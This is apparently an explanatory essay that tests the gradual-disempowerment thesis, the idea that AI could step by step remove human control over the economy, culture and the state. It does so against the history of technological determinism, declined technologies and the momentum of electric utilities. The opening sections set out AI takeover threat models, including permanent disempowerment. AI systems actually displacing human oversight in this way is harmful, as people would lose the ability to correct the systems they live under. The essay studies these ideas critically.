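# Did earlier technologies ever escape collective human control?

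## The claim under test and what would count as losing control

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without the sudden takeover that most stories of AI catastrophe describe. Firms, governments and audiences would replace people with cheaper or better machines in one task after another, until people lost control of the institutions they live under.

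The AI thesis depends on its proponents' claim that earlier technologies, however disruptive, could never cut people out, because none of them could run without people. People were arguing about whether technology escapes human control long before the dispute about AI. One camp, the technological determinists, holds that technology follows its own course or determines the shape of society. If they are right about even a few past cases, people may have had less control over earlier technologies than proponents of the AI thesis suggest. Judging this requires an exact statement of the proponents' claim and a standard for "losing control" strict enough that some cases will not meet it.

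### The argument in six steps

The fullest statement of the claim is *Position*, a paper that Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues released in January 2025 and then published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It presents an argument and reports no experiments.

1. People live within large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their future in return. These systems are "fairly aligned": on the whole they reward and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
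2. Two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, and this dependence ties them to human interests even when nobody is steering.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
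5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn economic power into influence over the law, and then use the law to gain more economic power.
6. Drift in several systems at once would probably leave people unable to command resources or to influence what happens, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call the dependence in the second step implicit alignment, the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, service and attention. They illustrate it with somebody buying a coffee. The buyer gives no instructions to the farmer, the shipping line or the café, and none of them has to care about the buyer. They supply the coffee because the buyer will pay for it, and the buyer can usually pay because some employer needs the buyer's work. The café also needs its staff, who will spend their wages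 on things they want. Nobody had to decide that the economy should serve coffee drinkers. If employers stopped needing workers, cafés would still make coffee for whoever could pay, but it is much less clear who would be able to.

One of the authors, the University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, made the same point about governments in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because economies grew fastest where people were free, could own property and ran their own lives.

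### What the argument assumes about earlier technologies

Kulveit and colleagues think that earlier technologies either made people more productive, as the tractor did for farmers, or automated a narrow task, as the power loom did with weaving. In both cases, the economy still needed workers. Weavers who lost their work suffered, sometimes badly, but there were other jobs that no machine could do. They think AI would be the exception because it could replace people in nearly everything, including the jobs that displaced workers might have moved to. They add that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

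The paper does not claim that earlier technologies reliably served human goals. It uses the hedged phrase "fairly aligned" and grants that societal systems have produced abhorrent outcomes. Duvenaud went further, telling 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak and that economic, cultural and geopolitical forces already push societies towards outcomes that no one would endorse. His small example is clickbait, in which every participant is human. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to something better loses the audience. His large example is a world war that everyone can see coming, where the efforts to prevent it make matters worse.

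So a list of technologies that turned out badly would not refute the argument, and would even lend some support to its fourth step. History can test the argument's causal premise, that large systems stayed tied to people's interests because they needed people. Two kinds of cases would count against it. In the first, a technology needed people at every step, but those people still could not stop it from producing something they hated. Such cases would suggest that being needed protects people less than the argument supposes. In the second, a state stopped needing its people, but they kept their influence anyway. The nearest evidence on this second kind comes from states that live on oil revenue.

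### Control where nobody is in charge

Writers on "loss of control" seldom define control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, even though it happens every day as people wish, because it would happen anyway. A lottery winner did not control the draw because they could not win reliably. In this framework, an individual or group in control can set and revise goals and has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also has enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts do not have aims that conflict with those of the whole.

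This description fits a company or a government fairly well, but it doesn't fit humanity. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from interactions among billions of people. For humanity as a whole, they treat control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine which future humanity lives in.

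The same paper allows an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as one might infer that mathematicians as a body are trying to discover mathematical truths. By that test, a whole society could hardly ever lose control, because whatever it did would look like what it wanted. We can avoid this problem by looking for evidence of what people wanted that does not depend on what they got, such as votes, petitions, strikes, laws and treaties.

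Collective control means the ability of the people affected by a technology, acting through their institutions, to notice an outcome they do not want and change it. This definition is narrower than that of Chin and colleagues, but it keeps their loop, since noticing is sensing and changing takes both a decision and an intervention. It does not require foresight, so a society that blunders into a harm and then removes it has collective control. It also does not require that majorities get their way at once. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wants a particular data centre shut cannot simply have it shut, because it must go through courts and procedures, which are among the institutions through which people act.

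Control also comes in degrees and at different levels. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a lorry driver who skids on a wet road has lost control of the lorry but may still deliver the goods. They also count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control, a definition so broad that everyone regularly loses control. By their own account, whether a system recovers matters more.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts delegation as a loss of control only when people can no longer change the objectives, rules and authority they have handed over. A city that lets an engineer time its traffic lights keeps control as long as it can overrule the engineer. The paper reserves "permanent disempowerment" for a condition in which people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it, and it warns that formal authority could outlast real influence.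 Historical cases can show that a loss lasted fifty years, or several thousand, but they can't establish that it was permanent, so they are weaker evidence about whether a loss could be irreversible.

### Control is not the same as benefit

An uncontrolled change may leave most people better off. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer while the country became far richer. He expects that AI might likewise bring a long period in which people are disempowered but comfortable, with cheap goods, excellent services and luxury apartments, while a machine economy they do not direct grows around them.

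Chin and colleagues remark that control has no bearing on whether a goal is good. An electorate can demand a war, get the war it demanded, and be ruined by it. So neither rising incomes and longer lives nor misery shows whether people controlled a technology. Results are much easier to measure than control, so it is tempting to use them as a substitute.

### Four tests

Four questions pull these matters apart.

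- Was the outcome chosen? Either somebody with the authority to decide aimed at it, or it added up out of many decisions about other things.
- Did it go against what those affected wanted? Evidence from the time of the change is the most useful, since people who grow up with a technology often come to want what it supplies.
- Did attempts to correct it fail? If nobody tried, the case reveals little about whether anyone could have succeeded.
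- Would it continue if people stopped taking part? This question bears directly on implicit alignment, because a process that stops when people walk away still needs them.

People have lost collective control when nobody chose an outcome and those affected disliked it and tried but failed to change it. This is true even if the outcome depends on people at every step. If it would also continue without them, it has escaped in the fullest sense. A process that runs without people has not escaped if it does what they want or stops when they intervene.

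Suppose a stallholder in a town market buys a loudspeaker to be heard. Neighbouring traders buy louder ones, and within a year shoppers and traders all hate the noise, though nobody chose it. The council bans loudspeakers, but the ban fails because any trader who obeys it loses customers to one who doesn't. The town has lost control of the noise in its market, even though the noise depends on the traders and stops every evening when they go home.

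Suppose instead that the ban works within a week. Nobody chose or wanted the noise, but it was only a side effect, and the town dealt with it. Almost every technology has unintended effects. If one were enough for an escape, almost every technology would have escaped and the word would be useless. A side effect becomes a loss of control when serious attempts to correct it fail.

Or suppose the owner of the market put up the loudspeakers, sells advertising on them and ignores all complaints. The noise is just as bad for the shoppers, and they have just as little say in it, but the owner chose it and could end it tomorrow. Here a few people control the many, which is different from nobody being in control and calls for a different remedy. The townspeople can try to outvote the owner, sue or buy the market. When the noise comes from a hundred competing stallholders, there is no one person to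 remove, and ending it takes an agreement that the stallholders will keep.

People can talk about "controlling technology" without making clear whose control they mean. The 2019 essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* contrasts several meanings that writers have given the phrase. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about makers losing control of what they had made, and liked to cite the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do the chores and cannot stop it. Later critics asked whose control was at stake, since a device can do everything its makers intended and still fail the people who have to live with it. In North Korea, one of Duvenaud's examples, a few people are clearly in charge, but the rest have almost no say over the state.

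It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that someone intended every bad outcome. A road system that shuts people out was not necessarily designed to do so. In a 1974 biography, Robert Caro wrote that Robert Moses, the official who shaped New York's roads, had the overpasses on the way to Long Island's beaches built too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black city residents. The story became a standard example of infrastructure built to serve a political purpose. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* says that later work discredited it, although Moses's prejudices are not in doubt.

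The gradual-disempowerment argument is mainly about nobody being in control. Duvenaud expects competition to constrain any party in office so tightly that it has to disempower the population, whatever it promised voters. He told Wiblin that he does not exactly fear a particular party taking power and keeping it. A past technology that served a ruling group against everyone else is therefore a poor match for his prediction, however cruel the result. One that even the rulers could not stop would be a closer match.

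## The argument that technology follows its own course

Both determinist claims, that technology follows its own course and that it determines the shape of society, come in stronger and weaker versions. If the strongest were true, every serious attempt to stop or redirect a technology would have failed, and case histories would be unnecessary. Hardly anyone has claimed this, and most of the disagreement is about how much weaker the true version is.

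### Ellul and the most efficient method

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the boldest version of this argument, in books published from the 1950s onwards. *Technique and Control*, a study of his thought, explains that he used "technique" to mean all the methods people apply to get the most efficient result in any field. Technique in this sense includes lathes, filing systems, advertising campaigns and training plans for athletes, as well as the habit of mind behind them, of calculating, measuring and preferring whatever works best.

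Ellul thought that the most efficient method more or less selects itself. Nearly everyone agrees in a general way on ends such as health, comfort and safety, so people argue only about means. Means can be measured, and once someone shows that one method yields more for the same effort, a person who prefers another has no respectable reason to give. A hospital manager choosing between two ways of scheduling operations still signs the order, but the choice follows from the figures. In a passage that the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Ellul wrote that a person in this position is only "a device for recording effects and results" and that a machine could do the job. Ellul granted that people do abandon methods that have worked well, but said they do so only after finding them less efficient by some other measure.

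Each technique also creates a demand for more techniques. Better ways of making cars led to advances in mass production, materials and logistics. Cars brought smog, traffic jams and sprawling suburbs, and engineers and planners devised further techniques to deal with those. Successes and failures both lead to more techniques, and this growth can happen without anyone wanting it. Because techniques depend on one another, a reformer who wants to change one has to change many.

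As Winner stresses, Ellul held that people want, think and decide at every step, and that technique advances only by meeting social needs. But he complained that people's wants have already adapted to technique, so their decisions no longer guide it.

The trouble with the argument is that efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and somebody has to choose which output to count. The hospital manager could count operations per day or patients alive a year later, and the two counts may favour different schedules. Ellul would reply that people no longer ask such questions. Perhaps they often don't, but that habit can change. He also gave little attention to who funded new technology. *Technique and Control* points out that military demand for accurate artillery calculations drove the first development of the computer, and that the US Department of Defense developed the network that grew into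 the internet. A general drive for efficiency does not explain why computers were first developed for artillery.

### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

Winner kept the parts of this literature that he thought he could defend. He accepted that people choose and direct many technological changes, but he thought that some important kinds of change could not sensibly be called chosen.

Winner uses the term "technological drift" for the unanticipated ways in which many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact. Nobody steers the combined result, even though people still control each device. Winner thought this was awkward for the standard American theory of democracy, which holds that people organise to fight threats to their interests. They cannot organise against an effect they have not noticed, and by the time they notice it they may only be able to ask for compensation.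 He wrote that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began to study its effects on them.

Nobody could have foreseen some of these effects. Others, such as the rising noise of cities, were easy to foresee and limit, but nobody did. Winner suspected that this neglect was half deliberate. Industrial societies expect a new technology to do more than its designers planned, and they like the unplanned benefits, so they are reluctant to demand a full account of the consequences in advance.

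Drift, judged by the four tests, shows that nobody chose an outcome, and sometimes that people disliked it, but not that correction failed. If nobody tried to make the streets quieter, we cannot tell from the noise whether they could have.

The idea of a technological imperative starts from the fact that a device works only when its surroundings supply what it needs. Winner observed that hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them, and a hospital that wanted to offer the operation then had to find donors. Anyone who chooses a means to a result must also provide what that means requires, and whatever those requirements need in turn. The obligation grows stronger once lives depend on the result, so in a country that heats its homes and lights its hospitals with electricity, anyone who objects to building enough power stations sounds malicious or irrational.

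Winner compared having a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to a long series of others that they could not have listed beforehand. Even in this comparison, somebody made the first decision. An imperative binds people only as long as they want the result, although giving it up may become harder every year. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum for a related process, in which a large system becomes harder to change as equipment, skills, firms and rules build up around it.

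In the third process, which Winner called reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His clearest example is the American college entrance test. Schools want to educate pupils, and universities want to know how well they have done it. To compare very large numbers of applicants, universities rely on a test that a computer can mark, so it can measure only what a pupil can express by filling in squares during a four-hour exam. Pupils and teachers learn what the test rewards and practise that, so a test that began as a way to measure education comes to help define it. By the 1970s people were concerned that basic writing skills were deteriorating, and a testing official reported that teachers feared schools would not value writing if the test left it out.

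Winner thought that large organisations do something similar on a larger scale. They bind suppliers and customers to them so that the market cannot constrain them, and they influence the agencies that regulate them. They advertise to create demand for what they already make, or announce a shortage or a foreign threat that only their own expansion can meet. When they have finished the job they were set up to do, they look for another. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, missions to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner wrote that the underlying argument for every such proposal was that the country should not let such a great organisation fall apart.

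This pattern is recognisable, but it can occur even when people are in charge. NASA's managers, its contractors and the cities that housed them all knew what they wanted, though they did not always get it. Winner lists the American supersonic airliner among his examples, although Congress had stopped funding it in 1971. He did not try to measure how common reverse adaptation is, but suggested that others might work out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits the pattern.

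### The order of inventions

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that inventions have to come in a particular order, at least in the technology of production. In his view, a society has to go through the hand mill before it can reach the steam mill, and has to master electricity before it can have nuclear power.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence, though he said they did not amount to proof. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are all working along one frontier. Most advances are small, and nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom. Scientists can also say in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or fifty years, although Heilbroner knew that some such forecasts had been ludicrous.

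His explanation of the sequence is stronger than his evidence for it. People can build only what they know how to build and what their workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy, nobody could have run an industry on steam, however much they knew about it. Many trades also had to change together, which took specialised firms and a stock of capital that had built up slowly.

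Heilbroner then asked how far machines shape society. Karl Marx had written that the hand mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner agreed that a technology needs a particular kind of workforce. Craftsmen could work at home and at irregular hours, but factory workers had to be at the machines while they were running. He doubted that technology's influence went much further. The Soviet Union ran similar machinery without capitalists, so Marx would have been more accurate if he had written "industrial manager".

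Heilbroner also conceded that societies influence which inventions take hold. The French and then the English developed interchangeable parts, but the system took hold only in America, because the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. He settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism", and he confined it to one period. Under capitalism, and under a socialism that also tries to maximise output, uncoordinated decisions keep producing new machines, while the public bodies that might guide them are still rudimentary. He thought the problem would remain until people built much stronger institutions.

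Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems. When two inventors file for a patent on the same day, the invention was clearly within reach and somebody wanted it. We can't infer what would have happened if a government had banned it, because no government was trying to. The order in which inventions become possible limits what people can build at a given time, but it doesn't force them to build everything they can or to use it in a particular way.

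In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three ideas that people had been calling technological determinism. On the normative account, technology dominates society because people have let efficiency and productivity crowd out their other standards. On the unintended-consequences account, it dominates because nobody can foresee its effects. On the nomological account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave society only one possible path. Bimber thought that only the last deserves to be called determinism, because people could change their standards, and unforeseen effects make the future uncertain rather than fixed.

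Ellul's argument about efficiency is mostly normative, and Winner's idea of drift concerns unintended consequences. Heilbroner's sequence comes closest to the nomological account, though his qualifications keep it from fully matching. The distinction matters here because determinism and loss of control can each occur without the other. People may lose control of a technology through drift even though the outcome was not inevitable, so refuting determinism would not establish that they were in control. It is also possible that the steam mill was bound to follow the hand mill, even in a society fully able to regulate its steam mills.

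### How the bicycle got its shape

In the 1980s a group of sociologists known as social constructivists disputed the idea of a fixed path by studying how particular devices got their designs. They hold that several designs are usually possible and that the one that prevails depends on which groups of people care about the device and what they want from it. Their standard example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analyzed in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984).

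Pinch and Bijker thought that the usual history of the bicycle, in which designs improve in a straight line toward the modern one and the penny-farthing is an odd detour, makes sense only to someone who already knows the outcome. In the 1870s the penny-farthing was a success. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn and made the machine faster. It also put the rider high above the ground, with a good chance of being thrown over the handlebars.

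Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because riding one was a way of showing off. Women and older men found it dangerous, and women also had to manage long skirts and other people's ideas of decency. Pinch and Bijker argued that there were in effect two machines, one for daring riders and an unsafe one for everybody else, and that whether the bicycle worked depended on which group was judging it. The groups also saw different problems, so some inventors built tricycles and others lowered the front wheel. In 1879 Harry Lawson brought out a low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel, roughly the modern arrangement, but it took many years for that design to replace the others.

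The air-filled tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced in 1888, shows the process best. Dunlop meant it to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem and thought the fat tyres ridiculous. Once riders using them began to win races, racing cyclists came to value the tyres for their speed, and opposition faded. By the end of the 1890s, the low bicycle with air-filled tyres had become the standard design.

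A determinist can reasonably reply that chain drive lets a bicycle with small wheels go as fast as one with a large wheel, so once manufacturers could make good chains, the penny-farthing would probably have been replaced no matter who enjoyed riding it. On this view, social groups affected the timing and the details, but mechanics determined the result. Both sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about how much of it could have gone differently.

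The bicycle is also a poor test of collective control. Riders and makers influenced the design through what they bought, raced and mocked, but nobody was trying to correct an outcome that most people disliked. The case shows that people shape technology, but not whether they can do so together and on purpose when rivals could gain by refusing to cooperate.

### The argument returns with AI

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than about material facts. An exchange that began in October 2025 fits this description well. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that nobody can prevent this automation. They compare humanity to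 a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the stream's arrival at the valley floor.

Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence resembles Heilbroner's. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also cite isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, money, tax officials and a professional army in a society that had developed apart from his own for more than ten thousand years.

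They then answer the objection that countries have restrained some technologies. They say restraint is easy when there is a substitute. The United States could largely stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal, oil and gas. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, and that the record there is bad. They cite nuclear weapons, which many states built and stockpiled despite efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but still could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years.

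Human cloning is the exception they take most seriously. They answer that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that societies can delay or regulate a technology but cannot forgo one that offers its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, which is a narrower claim than the stream metaphor suggests.

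Most of these examples are better evidence for the essay's thesis than for a loss of collective control. The users and sellers of encryption wanted it, Protestant readers wanted their books, and manufacturers in other countries wanted British machines. In each case a government failed to keep something from people who wanted it, so it is hard to meet the second of the four tests, that the outcome went against what those affected wanted. Nuclear weapons are the only example on the list for which there is a good case that many of the people affected did not want the technology and could not get rid of it.

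Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism*, an essay whose title compares the thesis to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that civilisations converge as reliably as Mechanize claims. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

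This counts against the claim that similar problems always produce similar technology. It is not evidence of restraint, because Drago gives no sign that anyone considered the cart and rejected it. He argues, fairly, that the determinist must accept either that civilisations decide which technologies to pursue or that the best solution does not always turn up. If only the second is true, people would have no more control than the determinist claims.

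His argument about renewable energy is a stronger objection. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors who were worried about the climate put money into wind and solar power while it was still uneconomic, and kept at it until the price came down. People can therefore pay to create a substitute for a technology, which makes restraint much easier. Mechanize treats the absence of a substitute as a fixed condition that decides whether control is possible, but people can sometimes change it.

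Drago also finds it odd that people who think full automation is inevitable are recruiting engineers to bring it about. This objection is weaker, because a person can believe that something is coming anyway and still want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they see the choice as whether to hasten the change. But belief in inevitability may affect what happens, since engineers who think it is pointless to refuse to build something are less likely to refuse. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an article in the magazine Technology and Society, opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, there are consequences when influential people believe it does.

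Two further assumptions in the essay have had too little attention. The first is that people will remain about as bad at coordinating as they have been. Treaties, inspections and international agencies are inventions too, and if people got better at making and keeping agreements, they could refuse technologies that they can't refuse now. The second is that delay hardly matters. China kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for several centuries after it began exporting silk. The secret eventually got out, which fits Mechanize's argument, but the delay lasted for generations. If a technology's effects depend on the conditions in which it arrives, thirty extra years to prepare for it could matter a good deal.

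### Which societies count as evidence

A determinist can respond to the case of the Mesoamerican cart, and to similar cases, by saying that we can learn nothing about a modern industrial economy from premodern societies. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who has been collecting cases in which societies took unexpected technological paths, discusses this response in *No True Scotland*, a 2026 essay. He compares it to insisting that no true Scotsman would do a certain thing, then disqualifying every Scotsman who does it.

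Maas criticises several criteria that people use to decide which societies count as properly technological. If the criterion is stone monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on those things. Lasting works of art are a poor criterion because much of what past societies made was wooden. In the second century, for example, the Kushans built wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning burned them down. Good government is also a poor criterion, because many cruel states were inventive. Military survival fails too, because societies with simpler technology sometimes defeated or outlasted empires.

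Maas responds more carefully to the idea that a society matters to the extent that it led towards the Industrial Revolution. Heilbroner came close to this view in a later essay, where he wrote that technical change looks more haphazard before capitalism because no steady economic pressure guided it. Maas objects that historians still disagree about what made the Industrial Revolution possible. Some stress cheap coal, and others the printing press, population or a culture of improvement. Until they agree, he argues, nobody can say which earlier paths were dead ends. He advises including the premodern cases and then debating how much weight each deserves.

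That seems right as a rule of evidence, but it doesn't refute Heilbroner's point. He expected technology to follow a regular path only where market competition operates, so he had a principled reason to set some societies aside. A society that developed differently in isolation shows that other paths exist, but not that a society could stay on one with a rival nearby, which is the situation Mechanize has in mind. Testing the claim that rivalry favours societies that adopt a powerful technology, whether or not their members want it, requires cases in which rivals are present. The most frequently cited case is Tokugawa Japan and its firearms.

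### Technologies that societies declined

Modern examples avoid the problem of isolation. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, listed technologies that seemed valuable but that people had slowed or avoided, often out of caution or on ethical grounds. Her list includes human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering, gene drives and nuclear power. It also includes vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills several hundred thousand people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Grace added that valuable technologies can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

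Maas had begun a larger survey of "paths untaken", his term for technologies that societies delayed, held back from, or abandoned after developing them. He had gathered about 160 candidate cases and was trying to explain each one. He called the list preliminary and said many entries needed much more investigation.

Both collections contain only cases chosen because people showed restraint, so we cannot use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds. That would require listing the technologies that looked valuable and feasible at a certain date, then counting how many of them were later developed. But the collections do show that restraint happens, in rich and competitive countries as well as in remote ones, which is enough to refute the claim that people will build anything useful once they can.

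A determinist can accept nearly every entry in the catalogues and still maintain the narrower claim that Barnett and colleagues end with, that nobody turns down a decisive advantage. The catalogues mostly list technologies valuable to humanity rather than ones that would give someone an advantage over a rival. A vaccine against streptococcus, for example, would save a great many lives, but it would not allow one country to overrun another or one firm to ruin its competitors.

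Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always decide afterwards that a technology people declined was not decisive. The danger is real, but it depends on how the determinist argues. The answer about cloning is legitimate because it rests on the fact that children take a long time to grow up, which anyone can check without knowing whether cloning went ahead. It would stop being legitimate if every new exception needed a new excuse. To keep the thesis testable, its defenders would have to state beforehand how large an advantage must be, how soon it must arrive, what would count as a substitute and how long a delay would count as a refusal. Mechanize's essay specifies none of these. One generation without cloning is too short to count against the thesis, and the essay does not specify how many generations would be enough.

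## American electric utilities: how a large system resists change

People can often shape a technology easily when it is new, but hardly at all fifty years later. Thomas Hughes based his idea of technological momentum on this difference. He developed it by studying the history of electric power, where cities that started with the same machines ended up with very different systems.

### When the choice was still open

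Early in the twentieth century, engineers in London and Chicago knew the same physics and could buy much the same equipment. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares the power systems they built. In Chicago, a few large stations supplied cheap power through a single system. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, and its suppliers used ten frequencies. A Londoner's toaster, office lights, street lamps and reading lamp might all run on different kinds of electricity.

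Hughes found that the reason for this was political, not technical. British engineers were well trained and their stations were well designed, but from 1882 Parliament passed laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, many of them medieval. The British valued their local governments, and a local government could not regulate or buy a power system that spread far beyond its borders.

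This exercise of collective control succeeded, but it left London with electricity that cost more than Chicago's, and people used less of it. The essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* adds that the patchwork held back London's industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly.

### What builds up

When Samuel Insull took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, about twenty firms sold electricity in the city. By 1907 he had merged them into a near-monopoly called Commonwealth Edison, according to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. Alternating current let him send power over long distances, and larger steam turbines produced cheaper electricity. Part of that saving came from geometry, since a steam pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam. One big turbine also needs fewer staff than two small ones.

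Insull installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905, and by 1929 his company had a 208-megawatt one. American households paid about $5.44 per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, both in 2004 dollars. Lower prices led people to use more electricity, which justified even larger turbines.

As the electric system accumulated machinery, it also accumulated groups of people with something to lose if it changed direction. Bankers earned money by lending to utilities, and manufacturers by equipping them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Cornell created degrees in electrical engineering, and their graduates made careers in the industry. Households bought appliances. Managers favoured what Hughes called conservative inventions, which improve an existing system, over radical ones that might replace it.

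The law also added to the momentum. Insull called for state regulation as early as 1898, arguing that electricity was a natural monopoly, a business that one supplier can run more cheaply than several. A state commission would make the monopoly respectable and discourage cities from taking it over. It would also make the company's income more secure, so investors would lend at lower rates.

State legislatures later gave the commissions too little money to match the utilities' lawyers and consultants. The regulators also enjoyed being associated with an industry whose prices kept falling. Hirsh and Sovacool conclude that the utilities had captured their regulators. The commissions were the public's main means of controlling the system but had come to help sustain it, though few customers wanted to use that control while prices were falling.

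### Why momentum is not autonomy

Hughes thought that large systems get their momentum from people who have investments, jobs and habits to protect, and that those people can change their minds. He rejected the idea that such systems were "driverless vehicles carrying society to destinations unknown". Even a system with high momentum, he thought, could change course through a combination of "contingency, catastrophe and conversion". In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he cited Britain's rejection of large power systems as a case of a culture defending its values against a technology that did not suit them.

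*Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, draws a gloomier conclusion from the same idea. It accepts that technology as such does not determine society but argues that large systems have "deterministic features" and that even governments struggle to steer them. The two readings are closer than they sound, because a system that takes fifty years to redirect may seem autonomous to people who spend their working lives under it, even though it is not.

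High momentum need not last, either. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) extends Hughes's account of growing systems to old ones. Managers rearrange old systems to cope with new pressures, outsiders challenge the managers' control, and many systems eventually shrink, as French railways and British coal did.

### A model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) explains more exactly how early events can settle a technology's future. His model applies to technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Puffert gives a simple numerical version in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on how economic outcomes depend on their history.

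Technologies A and B do the same job, and each new user chooses one and keeps it. Half the users value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value for later users, perhaps because makers learn from experience. The two kinds of user arrive in random order.

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival. Suppose A reaches 50 users when B has 29. For a user who naturally prefers B, A is now worth 8 + 5 = 13 and B is worth 10 + 2.9 = 12.9. That user chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later. The tipping point is a lead of more than 20, because 20 extra adopters at 0.1 each cancel such users' two-point preference for B. B would win in the same way if it got that far ahead. With these numbers, one will take over after about 440 arrivals on average, but nobody can tell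 beforehand which.

In the model, delay also raises the subsidy needed to win back the users who prefer B. A subsidy of 0.2 is enough when A leads by 21. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8, which is almost as much as B was originally worth to them.

In this version, neither result is worse overall, since half the users get their favourite either way. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes. A starts out worth 10 and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user chooses A because it is worth more, and so does each later user. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with the same number.

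The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can look ahead. Someone who owned B could sell it below cost until it caught up, then raise the price. Puffert replies that lock-in happens when people cannot know which option will turn out better, as is often the case with a new technology.

Arthur did not expect his model of lock-in to fit electricity generation. Good sites for dams run out, for example, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as its use spreads. For reasons like this, he thought most ways of generating power would share the market. Momentum is a vaguer idea than lock-in, but it covers the finance, training and law that held the utilities' system together.

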